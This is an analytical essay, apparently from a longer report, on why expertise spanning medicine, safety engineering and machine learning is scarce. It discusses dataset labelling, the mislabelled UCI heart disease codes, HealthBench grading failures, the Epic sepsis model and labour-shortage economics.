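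Then the experts have to agree on what the labels mean. Suppose a patient writes that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. One doctor marks the message as urgent. Another opens her medical record, sees a normal heart scan from last week and marks it as "can wait". Both decisions are medically sound, but if the model receives only the message, the second label trains it to treat a tight chest as harmless. The team must either hide the records from the doctors or give them to the model, and only someone who knows both how doctors decide and what the model receives is likely to spot the problem. Cha and colleagues also found that labellers keep meeting cases that the instructions don't cover. Each rule added to cover them may contradict earlier labels.

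To measure disagreement, the team has two doctors label the same messages separately. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If each doctor marks 5% of messages as urgent, two doctors who chose at random would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

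A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The doctors agree on 92% of the messages, but their kappa is only 0.16. *RideWay* (2026) tests how efficiently AI agents complete tasks. Two annotators agreed on only 18 of 23 pairs (78%), but their kappa was 0.66 because chance alone would have made them agree on only about 36%. The test's own efficiency formula matched the two annotators less well, with kappas of 0.18 and 0.38.

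A low kappa shows that the doctors disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the instructions are unclear, the team can rewrite them. If one doctor is careless, the team can replace that doctor. If medicine has no settled answer, the team can keep both labels so that the model learns that the case is uncertain.

Checking takes longer than outsiders expect. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, annotators judged every step of an agent's attempt and spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. That comes to about 1,500 to 6,100 hours for 305 tasks, or roughly one to four years of one person's work. Each annotator had an experienced reviewer, but the reviewers struggled to give full feedback on work this long.

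Finally, somebody has to write down who labelled the messages, what they could see, how they settled disagreements and which patients the data leave out, since nobody can work this out later from the labels. Somebody also has to maintain the dataset for as long as the clinic uses the program, because medical advice and the way patients write both change.

People with half of this knowledge do finish datasets, but with difficulty. One practitioner had to make tests for a translation service although the team didn't know all the languages, and found it hard to tell whether the data met the service's needs. Cha and colleagues interviewed only people on the machine-learning side, many of them recruited through personal contacts, so their account leaves out how doctors or labellers see the same work.

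### Why models earn the credit

The best-known evidence for the credit view comes from Google. In the middle of 2020, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 practitioners who applied AI to problems such as cancer detection, loans and wildlife poaching. They were looking for what they called data cascades, in which a problem with the data sets off a chain of further problems, often long afterwards. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. The study names four causes:

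| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real world differed from the training data or kept changing | 55% | 57% | 43% | 63% |
| The team knew too little about the field | 43% | 48% | 57% | 25% |
| The people involved had conflicting rewards | 32% | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Organisations documented data poorly for one another | 21% | 17% | 36% | 13% |

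A model trained on clean pictures could misclassify a drop of oil on a microscope image as cancer. In India, a team predicted where poachers would strike next, but patrollers said the places were wrong. The data lacked most past attacks, so patrols that trusted the model might have left poachers free to work elsewhere. An American robotics project lost four months of medical data because collaborators had changed the format without understanding its purpose, but a team collecting data in a Nordic ocean saved much of its dataset because somebody had noted the time of a lunch break.

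The row on conflicting rewards mostly concerns nurses, patrollers and farmers who had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, so it isn't a measure of how little credit researchers get for data. One Indian health worker stopped bothering because her pay stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good her data were. The evidence about researchers' careers comes from the practitioners' comments, with no percentage attached. They said that papers about models bring citations and jobs, that data work is hard to track and reward, and that clients and funders don't like paying for it.

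Data work is likely to earn too little credit even where managers mean well. Someone who improves a model can show a better score the next week, but preventing a labelling mistake leaves nothing to show. The mistakes that others make may take two or three years to surface, and by then those people may have changed jobs. Everyone who uses a good dataset benefits from it, but the people who made it put in nearly all the effort.

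*Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021) compares data work with software engineering, which also used to reward speed over care. Companies learned to value code reviews and quality control only after decades of disastrous failures, and data work has not had a similar reform. The article also reports a talk on medical labelling, which needs people the speaker called workforce managers to coordinate the doctors, help write complicated grading guidelines and train the graders. This linking role takes real knowledge of medicine and machine learning, but an ambitious researcher could easily mistake it for administration.

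Some machine-learning researchers would answer that the field gives domain experts little credit because it has done well without them. In an old joke usually attributed to the speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek, the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Sambasivan and colleagues reply that the quantity of data brought the easy early gains but no longer helps much with rare or disputed cases. That seems right for medicine and aviation, where the rare cases are the fatal ones.

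The evidence that low credit causes the scarcity is weaker. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed people already doing data work, whom they found partly through professional networks. They didn't follow anyone who had turned down such work, or compare the careers of people who chose data with those of people who chose models. So there is good evidence that practitioners in 2020 felt data work went unrewarded, but it's less clear how many more people would do it if the rewards improved.

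### Synthetic data and models as judges

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical AI, and the others came from telecoms, industrial automation and companies that supply data or build general-purpose models. Many of the old complaints remain, but models now do much of the labelling and checking that people used to do.

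One engineer described how a team checks lane markings in three-dimensional scans of roads. There are far too many for people to inspect, so the team trains a model on the existing labels, runs it over all the data and looks for places where its output differs sharply from the label. These are often labelling mistakes, which the team corrects before the next round of training. But the method only finds labels that differ from the rest. If every labeller had drawn the markings 20 centimetres too far to the left, the model would have learned the same error and its output would match the wrong labels.

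Synthetic data, which a model or a simulation generates, has a similar weakness. One practitioner explained that when a team generates examples from a few real ones, the new examples cluster around the originals, so the larger dataset still does little to help the model learn borderline cases. But synthetic data can also be better than real data. Another practitioner trusted simulated distances more than outdoor measurements, which were unreliable, and a third used invented traffic scenes to cover events too rare to film. Choosing between real and synthetic data therefore takes someone who knows how the real measurements go wrong.

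A product owner described a gap in car-crash data that no amount of automatic checking would have found. The most violent crashes destroy the car's recording equipment. A team can study 10,000 crashes and believe it understands them, then realise that it lacks the worst 10%, which by the product owner's estimate include 95% of the fatal ones. Every record in the dataset may be accurate, so to notice the gap, someone has to know how a crash damages a car and ask where the data came from.

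In these interviews, Gopinath and colleagues found problems passing from stage to stage even in organisations with mature methods, where separate teams owned the sources, the model and the checks, but nobody owned the whole chain. An organisation like this may value data highly and still have no post for someone to trace a fault in a car's behaviour back to a label. Giving more credit to data work would not help much until somebody created that job. The sample leans heavily towards the car industry, and one researcher coded all the interviews, so the finding may not hold for hospitals or AI safety organisations.

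### The heart disease data

In the 1980s, doctors in Cleveland, Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, California, collected data on patients with suspected coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The University of California, Irvine (UCI), put the data online, and they became standard material for teaching machine learning and comparing algorithms. One column records the type of chest pain. According to the documentation, 1 means typical angina, 2 atypical angina, 3 pain that is not angina and 4 no symptoms.

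If the codes are read as documented, 73% of the patients without symptoms in the Cleveland data had coronary artery disease, compared with 30% of those with typical angina. But cardiologists have known for decades that typical angina is the kind of chest pain most likely to indicate the disease. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, November 2026) showed that the documentation lists the codes backwards. Code 4 means typical angina, code 1 means no symptoms, and the labels for codes 2 and 3 are also swapped.

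Pattabhi started with the original Cleveland study of 303 patients, published in 1986. It gives percentages for 16 groups of patients, divided by type of pain, sex and whether they had the disease. The UCI file matched none of the groups with the documented labels, but matched 15 with the labels reversed. The remaining published figure must be a mistake because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of patients. None of the other 23 ways to assign the four labels to the four codes matched more than nine groups.

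The 1986 study also published a formula for estimating risk. It starts at −2.29, adjusts for age and sex, and subtracts 1.10 × pain, where pain runs from 1 for typical angina to 4 for none. When Pattabhi fitted the same formula to the UCI file, the age and sex terms matched the published ones exactly, but the starting value was −7.77 and the pain term was +1.10. Reversed codes explain both differences. If the file records pain as *k* and the true value is 5 − *k*, then −2.29 − 1.10 × (5 − *k*) = −7.79 + 1.10*k*, which matches the fitted result apart from rounding.

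The raw records from the other three sites have separate entries for the three features that define typical angina: pain behind the breastbone, onset with exertion and relief with rest. Between 93% and 96% of patients with code 4 had all three. Of the 23 patients with code 1 and complete records, 22 had none.

A version of the Cleveland file dated March 1990 already contains the wrong labels, written out in words. They have since spread to OpenML and the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, two collections that researchers use to compare algorithms, and to two copies on the data-science site Kaggle, which together have about 400,000 downloads.

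To see how this affected research, Pattabhi drew a random sample of 150 publications that mentioned these data and SHAP, a method for showing how much each variable contributes to a prediction. Of the 124 he could read, 32 stated whether a particular type of chest pain went with higher or lower risk, and 25 of those were wrong. He traced 22 of the 25 errors to the faulty documentation. Nine of those 22 papers gave a medical explanation for the result, for example that severe heart disease often causes few symptoms. None of the 124 pointed out the reversal. Two of the seven papers that seemed correct were apparently right by luck, because they used a Kaggle copy that had also swapped the sick and healthy patients, which cancelled out the first error. Pattabhi did all the classifying himself, and his search required the word "asymptomatic", so the share of wrong papers is probably higher in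 his sample than in the literature as a whole.

Accuracy competitions could not expose the mistake, because a conventional statistical model uses only the codes, not the labels, and makes the same predictions whichever way round the labels are. Language models do read the labels. Pattabhi gave three small language models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain and asked whether the patient had the disease. With the wrong labels, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With the right labels, it did so 79% of the time. The labels made much less difference when the models received all 13 facts about each patient.

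A cardiologist would have found the result suspicious at once, but few cardiologists examine a practice dataset closely. Machine-learning students see it every year and have no reason to question it. Even knowing some of both subjects may not be enough, because the result has a plausible explanation. Doctors mostly send patients without chest pain for an examination of the arteries when something else worries them, so the ones in the data may be unusually ill. To catch the error, Pattabhi, who had no funding, had to doubt that explanation, find a paper from 1986 and refit its formula.

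The case fits the credit view well, since a researcher could publish a paper on these data without checking them and would have gained little from checking. But most users only wanted to know which algorithm predicted best, and the error hardly mattered for that purpose. The error became a problem when people began to draw medical conclusions from a dataset they had been using as an exercise.

### What 262 doctors could and couldn't fix

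OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer medical questions, which it released in 2025. For each of 5,000 questions, physicians listed things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks answers against the list. 186 of the physicians also judged answers themselves, which shows how closely the model's grading matches that of doctors and how closely the doctors match one another.

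Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same point disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Strict and lenient doctors were not the main reason, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. The questions mattered more:

| Type of question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
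|---|---|
| Clear question | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed no more about questions that medicine can't settle than about clear ones, but they disagreed more when a question left out facts such as the patient's age or other medicines. Someone who knows what a doctor would ask before answering can add these facts to the question, which is much cheaper than hiring more doctors to vote on the answer. However, missing facts explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. In 94% of cases only two doctors judged the answer, so there was no majority to show which of them was unusual.

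Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether the physicians' lists catch dangerous mistakes. They took a model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had a second model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, into a copy of each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, assessed 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of these reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

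Most often, the original and altered answers received the same score. Counting a tie as half a win, the original won 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a useless test. On HealthBench Professional, a related test with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the result was close to 50%. In one example, a dose a hundred times the right amount barely changed the score. The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses matter, but these were among the errors the lists of criteria were worst at detecting.

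A list works when its author foresaw which fact might be wrong, and even a careful doctor can't foresee every wrong dose of every drug. Farrow and colleagues tried two additions. When they specified which type of error the grader should look for, it caught 91% of invented studies but also flagged many real ones as invented. When they had a program check each claim against a web search, it flagged about 78% of the errors that the lists had missed, but it also flagged something in 55% of the unaltered answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had checked the originals for mistakes. The errors in the altered answers were also artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch.

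A rich company took HealthBench's data seriously and recruited hundreds of experts, which is the kind of support that data work lacks according to the credit view. The remaining errors come largely from the grading method, so having more doctors write more grading lists of the same kind would improve HealthBench only slowly. It probably needs a few people who know both how prescriptions go wrong and how an automatic grader applies a list.

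### What might earn data work more credit

Conferences have already started to give data work more credit. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, so a researcher who builds a good dataset can get a publication that employers recognise. Finding errors can earn credit too, as an early paper in the track did by showing that wrong labels in popular test sets can change which model scores best. Routine upkeep still earns no credit, so somebody who corrects the labels on a Kaggle page has nothing to put on a CV. Sambasivan and colleagues want employers to count documenting and repairing datasets towards promotion, as they count good software engineering, and want researchers to share authorship with the domain experts who help them.

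Documentation rules would be easier to enforce. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a well-known proposal from 2018, lists questions for creators to answer about how they made a dataset and what it is for, and Sambasivan and colleagues would make such disclosure compulsory for papers. The US National Academies have gone further, calling for data requirements. But the heart disease data did have documentation, which thousands of people trusted because it looked official, so a rule that only required documentation would not have helped. A speaker quoted by Aroyo and colleagues suggested borrowing unit tests from software engineering, which are small automatic checks that run whenever something changes. Some would check that labels have the right format and others that they have the right meaning. For the heart data, one line of code could check that most patients labelled "typical angina" have its three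 defining features, though it is difficult to know that this is the check to write.

Companies can also pay experts to label data, and many now do. The objection is that these experts have no influence over the questions they answer. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes two groups of annotators who did the same kind of work. Seven worked inside the company whose researchers designed the task, and it paid them by the hour. Another 40 worked outside it, received their instructions through an intermediary and were paid only for conversations that the company accepted. An outside annotator who thinks an instruction is wrong has to raise the problem through the intermediary and may lose pay for departing from the instruction, so following it is safer.

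How much say experts should have depends on what they are there for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people whose judgements train a model. They can apply the designers' standards on the designers' behalf, supply evidence about what is true or good, or have the authority to decide for themselves. A company that wants people to apply its standards has reason to remove labellers who disagree with the rest, but one that wants evidence may learn the most from disagreement. In its early work on training models from human feedback, Anthropic mostly chose annotators for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not screen them for agreement.

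In medicine and other safety-critical fields, there is a strong case for treating experts as a source of evidence, which means letting them challenge the categories as well as fill them in. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes how the team behind a teaching chatbot did something close to this by holding design sessions and revising its grading criteria as the work went on. This costs more than buying labels by the thousand. Linking roles are also still needed, because a doctor who objects to a category needs someone on the technical side who understands the objection and can change the test.

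## The view that the professions are trained apart

Few people understand both how prescriptions go wrong and how an automatic grader works. On the third view, this is because the usual education of doctors, engineers and machine-learning researchers doesn't teach both. Someone who wants to work across two of these fields has to learn the second one largely alone. If so, giving data work more credit would attract people, but many would still lack half the knowledge they need.

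The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of academic and industry researchers, makes the fullest case for this view. It covers systems that can cause physical harm, such as self-driving cars, medical robots and the power grid, and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Its main finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and that people in the two fields hardly talk to each other.

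### Two ideas of a good system

Safety engineers start by deciding where a system may operate. They might allow a self-driving car only on dry motorways in daylight. They then list what could go wrong there, estimate how likely and how harmful each failure is, and change the design until society will tolerate the remaining risk. If they can't make the car safe enough in fog, they don't let it drive in fog. Machine-learning researchers would rather train a model to handle fog, snow, darkness and roads it has never seen. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas, who describes these as two design philosophies and wants a new scientific community that understands both.

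Each approach suits its own purpose. Researchers learn little about building better models if they test them only in easy conditions, while engineers can't vouch for a model if nobody has written down the conditions it can handle. According to the National Academies, machine-learning projects often leave these conditions undefined. The model is meant for whatever resembles its training data, which was often collected for another purpose.

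The two fields also measure success differently. Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, told Frueh that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. Suppose one street scene in a hundred has a pedestrian on an unlit road, and a detector is right about 50% of those scenes and 99.5% of the rest. Its average accuracy is about 99% (0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 50%), which would look excellent in a paper, but it misses half the pedestrians on unlit roads.

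The required levels of accuracy also differ greatly. The National Academies compare an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a common safety requirement of no more than one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the classifier's errors are counted per picture, dangerous failures are often counted per hour in safety standards, and most misread pictures cause no accident. Still, more training is unlikely to close a gap of 30 million to one, so engineers have to design the rest of the system to catch the model's mistakes. In theory, six detectors that each miss 3% of obstacles would together miss fewer than one in a billion (0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but only if they failed independently, and fog can obscure every camera's view at once. Engineers therefore add radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and they need to know when the model is likely to fail to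 choose the right additions.

Working habits and regulation widen the gap. Safety projects traditionally follow the V-model, in which engineers write the requirements first, then check the system against them at every level, from single parts to the whole. Many machine-learning projects instead start from the available data and keep whichever model scores best. Safety rules also vary by industry. The National Academies note that the US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in development and the car regulator nearer the end. Most industries also require new tests or certification after a change, which is awkward when developers keep retraining a model. Some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. People can earn a machine-learning doctorate without encountering any of these rules, or qualify as safety engineers without ever training a model.

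### Requirements for data

A model learns from examples and not from written rules, so the National Academies conclude that engineers need to write data requirements that state how much data the model needs and how the examples must vary.

For a pedestrian detector, they would begin by listing situations, such as turning right across a crossing or passing a parked van. For each one they would specify the variation the data must cover, for example in light, weather, clothing and how much of the person is visible. They would then collect a small sample, train the model on increasing amounts of it and plot how quickly the errors fall. Suppose the error rate is 8% with 10,000 pictures and halves each time the number of pictures quadruples. Reaching 2% then takes 160,000 pictures, and reaching 0.5% takes 2.56 million. At some point adding a radar becomes cheaper than collecting more pictures,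 and only someone who understands both the learning curve and the rest of the car can say where that point is.

A separate team would write its own data requirements for testing, so that the tests don't have the same gaps as the training data. The committee also suggests that several teams write requirements independently and compare them, since close agreement is a sign that the requirements are sound. Engineers still lack good tools for much of this work, and the National Academies put better tools first on their list of research needs.

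Finding 4-1 of the same report calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering, the design of complex systems as a whole. This would require machine-learning researchers to consider the system around the model and safety engineers to accept parts whose behavior is never certain. Finding 5-7 calls for graduate courses that combine the design of machine-learning and computer systems with safety, security and cooperation between people and machines. The National Academies also want conferences that bring the two fields together, and training for working engineers and for regulators, who must judge the evidence companies give them.

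The committee makes a good case that the fields differ, but it didn't count the people who know both or compare projects that had such people with projects that didn't. Eight of the ten members who completed the work came from universities, which would teach the new courses. The report also leaves out chatbots. Restricting the conditions of use is harder for a general chatbot because people can ask it about anything. But an organisation that tests whether a chatbot can break into computer networks still needs security specialists and machine-learning researchers, who have also trained separately.

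### A sepsis alarm

Much of the work in linking roles is technical, though it looks like ordinary communication. People in these roles find out what users need, turn it into requirements, explain how uncertain the results are, and tell users and officials where the system fails. This work may become a larger part of engineering. Breaux and Singhal (2026) argue in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* that as AI makes code easier to write, effort moves to expressing and checking requirements.

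A hospital might want a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a program that detects 80% of them and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others will produce 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, and miss 10 patients.

The nurses have to decide who answers an alarm, how soon, and what that person may do before a doctor arrives. If each alarm takes 20 minutes, the 135 alarms take 45 hours, about 32 of them spent on patients without sepsis. Nurses also know how the hospital's data are collected. If they take temperatures every four hours at night, a program that updates every minute will still use old readings.

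The doctors have to agree on what counts as sepsis and when it begins, which is not obvious even to specialists. They also have to decide when an alarm is useful. Suppose they had started antibiotics for 25 of the 40 patients before the alarm sounded. Then only the alarms for the other 15 patients, one in nine of all alarms, gave them new information.

The researchers have to make sure that the program uses only information available at the time of the prediction, and they have to know what this information means. An order for antibiotics is an excellent predictor of sepsis because doctors order them when they suspect an infection, so a program that uses such orders may look impressive while repeating what the doctor already thinks. The researchers also need to be told how sensitive to make the alarm. A stricter setting might catch 60% of cases and raise false alarms for only 4% of the other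 patients:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis caught | 40 | 30 |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 38 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 44% |

The strict setting spares the nurses 57 false alarms but misses ten more patients. Researchers can calculate the results for both settings, but they aren't trained to judge which is better. Doctors and nurses can choose, provided someone explains the choice in terms of false alarms and missed patients rather than as a point on a curve.

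After these discussions, the alarm might be required to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases among adults on general wards before anyone orders antibiotics, and to go off for no more than 10% of the patients without sepsis, measured on the hospital's own records from the past year. This requirement is much harder to meet than "detect sepsis with 80% sensitivity". The program above would fail, since it caught only 15 of the 50 patients before the doctors acted.

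Someone also has to explain how far to trust the 80%. It is based on 50 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If the hospital lends the program to a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, it will raise 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, even if it distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it just as well there. Nurses need to know that the absence of an alarm doesn't rule out sepsis, and a regulator needs to know which kinds of patient nobody has tested the program on.

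### The Epic sepsis model

Many American hospitals had a real alarm of this kind, a sepsis model that Epic offered with its patient-records software. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, in which people who didn't build a model test it on patients it hasn't learned from. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At a setting within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alarms in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

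The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The alarms also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as users should do before relying on it. That may be fair, but it means every hospital that buys the model needs someone who can work with doctors and nurses to choose a setting and who can check the results on local patients. In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic was changing the data the model used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data first.

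In 2024, Kamran and colleagues published a second Michigan study, which examined the timing more closely. Across predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. Its predictions probably depended in part on signs that doctors were already worried.

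The 2021 study's senior author, Karandeep Singh, is a kidney specialist who also works on prediction models, so the case suggests that people with both kinds of knowledge catch errors that others miss. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such people caused the problem. Epic may have employed some and not listened to them, or hospitals may have bought the model without asking for an independent test.

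### What goes wrong between teams

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 people involved in ordinary machine-learning projects at 28 organisations, from start-ups to big technology companies. Teams had the most trouble agreeing on requirements, negotiating over training data, and building the finished model into a product.

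Data scientists often faced impossible demands. One project manager wanted to promise a client that the product would have no false positives, and the data scientist had to explain that this wouldn't work. One team was expected to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows. Some data scientists received data and a request for accurate predictions, but no explanation of what the predictions were for. Requirements rarely covered anything besides accuracy and data security. The word "performance" also caused confusion, because data scientists usually use it to mean a model's accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean speed.

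Teams in 13 of the organisations built the model first and designed a product around it later, while teams in another 13 started from the product. Only two organisations developed both together, and these reported fewer problems because the data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. Two organisations are too few to prove much, but the explanation is plausible.

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, found similar problems in 17 interviews, mostly at small companies. The managers of one shopping service were sure that users looked at wedding dresses, then honeymoons and later things for children, and wanted a model to predict when someone started on this path. The team lacked reliable labels and couldn't find the pattern in the data. The pattern may have been less common than the managers believed. One consultant had begun to turn down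 clients who knew too little about data, to avoid wasting time and money.

For *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a global semiconductor company, where data scientists work with physicists and optics engineers. Their findings are similar to those of older research, but the most serious of the 16 recurring challenges they identified was that people didn't know who was responsible for what. Teaching data scientists physics would not solve that, but a manager might by assigning responsibilities. Mailach and Siegmund's earlier study, *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023), attributes tensions between teams to a clash of cultures and data scientists' weak engineering skills, combined with organisations that keep the groups apart. Separate training therefore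 seems to be one cause among several.

These interviews come mainly from the technical side. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 people, of whom only two were domain experts and none were clients. Doctors or factory engineers might well complain about data scientists who never visited the ward or the production line.

### The forecast of millions of translators

In 2018 three McKinsey consultants wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that the linking role was a new profession, which they called "analytics translator". Translators would pick business problems that data could help solve, explain them to data scientists and make sure managers used the results. They needed to know their industry well but didn't have to build models. McKinsey's research institute estimated that the United States alone could need two to four million translators by 2026.

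By the end of 2026, no occupation of that size had appeared under that name. American labour statistics don't list these translators separately, so nobody can check the figure directly. It looks implausible, though, because it implied between 8 and 16 translators for each of the roughly 250,000 data scientists in the United States in 2024. McKinsey also advised companies on analytics projects, which gave it a reason to describe the need as large.

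The work itself is common, though, and seems to have become part of other jobs. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, analysed 500 adverts for machine-learning jobs and 500 for software engineers from five continents. Of the machine-learning adverts, 88.6% asked for collaboration, mostly with people in other roles, and 72.2% asked for communication. Software adverts asked for these skills about as often, but put more weight on teamwork and less on presenting results and dealing with an audience. Two people and a language model read the adverts, so the count includes indirect wording, such as a duty to explain solutions to partners without technical training. About a quarter of the communication requirements were worded this way, and a keyword search would have missed them.

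Fewer than half of the adverts that listed communication skills specified whom the employee would communicate with. Applicants can't tell from the rest whether the job involves working with surgeons or the marketing department, and the employer may not have decided. This makes the shortage hard to measure, because a company that needs someone to work with surgeons may advertise for a machine-learning engineer with good communication skills, hire one and still lack the person it needed. McKinsey was probably right that the work would spread, but wrong to expect a separate profession to do it.

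### Whether good documents would do

A serious objection to the whole view is that aircraft manufacturers have managed for decades without engineers who are also pilots and metallurgists. They divide the work, write down what each part must do and make someone responsible for every document. If machine-learning projects did the same, doctors and researchers could work together without learning each other's professions.

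Several studies support this. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023), based on 11 interviews, proposes documents for the whole system and for each part, with shared terms, an owner who approves each document and a record of every change. Nahar and colleagues also recommend written agreements about data and responsibilities, and found that few organisations had them. The finding about unclear roles at the semiconductor company also supports this.

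Shared tools can also help. *LLARS* (2026) describes a workspace where counselling experts and developers write instructions for a language model together, test them and rate the answers. The experts said that testing their instructions directly gave them a feel for how to phrase a task, which they would otherwise have needed a developer to provide. Both groups preferred the shared workspace to passing documents back and forth, but this evidence comes from interviews with nine people, reported by the tool's developers. In *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026), requirements documents written with the help of AI were rated higher than one written by hand. The AI organised and summarised the discussion, but participants still had to supply the knowledge and set the priorities.

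Defenders of the view reply that a document contains only what its writers thought to include. In the sepsis example, the crucial words are "before anyone orders antibiotics". A doctor may leave them out because it seems obvious that an alarm should come before treatment, and a researcher may leave them out because an antibiotic order looks like any other column in the data. Both could in good faith approve a document without those words. Asking several teams to write the requirements independently, as the National Academies suggest, would not help if the teams were all doctors or all researchers.

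Documents also go out of date quickly in machine learning, where people often learn what is possible only by trying. Nahar and colleagues report that existing data descriptions were almost never enough for model builders. One participant wanted to spend a week or two with one person who understood the data, and said that without constant contact people misread something and then build on the mistake.

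The reply is strongest for the first project of its kind. Once a hospital has learned to ask whether an alarm comes before the treatment, it can put the question on a form that the next team can use without knowing its history. Aircraft makers can rely on documents partly because earlier engineers learned, often from accidents, what the documents have to cover. People who apply machine learning to medicine have had much less time to learn this, and people who test frontier AI models have had even less.

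Organisations may therefore need fewer people with both kinds of knowledge than the third view implies, as long as these people join a project while its requirements are still open. They need not all know both subjects equally well. Nahar and colleagues recommend "T-shaped" professionals, who know one field deeply and enough of the others to work with the people in them. A nurse who can read the table of alarms, or a researcher who has spent a month on a ward, could fill much of the gap without a second degree.

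## The view that other employers pay more

People who can work with both doctors and machine-learning researchers are also useful to companies that sell AI to hospitals. The fourth view is that safety and correctness research is short of these people, and of experienced engineers, because other employers have hired them with better offers. If so, the skills aren't especially rare, and higher pay could bring people over within months, whereas training new people takes years.

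### What economists mean by a shortage

Economists wouldn't call it a labour shortage when an employer can't fill a post because it offers $100,000 for work that usually pays $200,000. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) describes a shortage as unfilled vacancies at the current wage. In the textbook account, a shortage can't last because employers raise pay to fill the vacancies, which attracts more workers and leads some employers to drop the post.

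Yet American employers seemed to be short of engineers and scientists for much of the period after the Second World War. The economists Blank and Stigler doubted this. A shortage should have pushed engineers' pay up, but they found that it had fallen since 1939 relative to that of doctors, lawyers and factory workers, as the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* recounts. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, suggested how a real shortage could persist. Employers raise pay gradually, and if demand grows in the meantime, the pay needed to fill every post keeps rising.

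Suppose 1,000 engineers each earn $200,000 and there are no vacancies. Every year, employers want 100 more engineers at any given salary. A pay rise of $1,000 brings in three more engineers and makes employers give up two posts, so it removes five vacancies. Over each year, employers raise pay by $100 for every vacancy they had when the year began.

| Year | Salary | Salary that would fill every post | Vacancies |
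|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $220,000 | 100 |
| 2 | $210,000 | $240,000 | 150 |
| 3 | $225,000 | $260,000 | 175 |
| 4 | $242,500 | $280,000 | 188 |
| 5 | $261,250 | $300,000 | 194 |

Pay rises by almost a third, but the number of vacancies nearly doubles. It levels off at 200, because by then pay goes up by $20,000 a year, which removes the same 100 vacancies that new demand adds. In general:

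lasting vacancies = yearly growth in demand ÷ share of vacancies that pay rises remove each year

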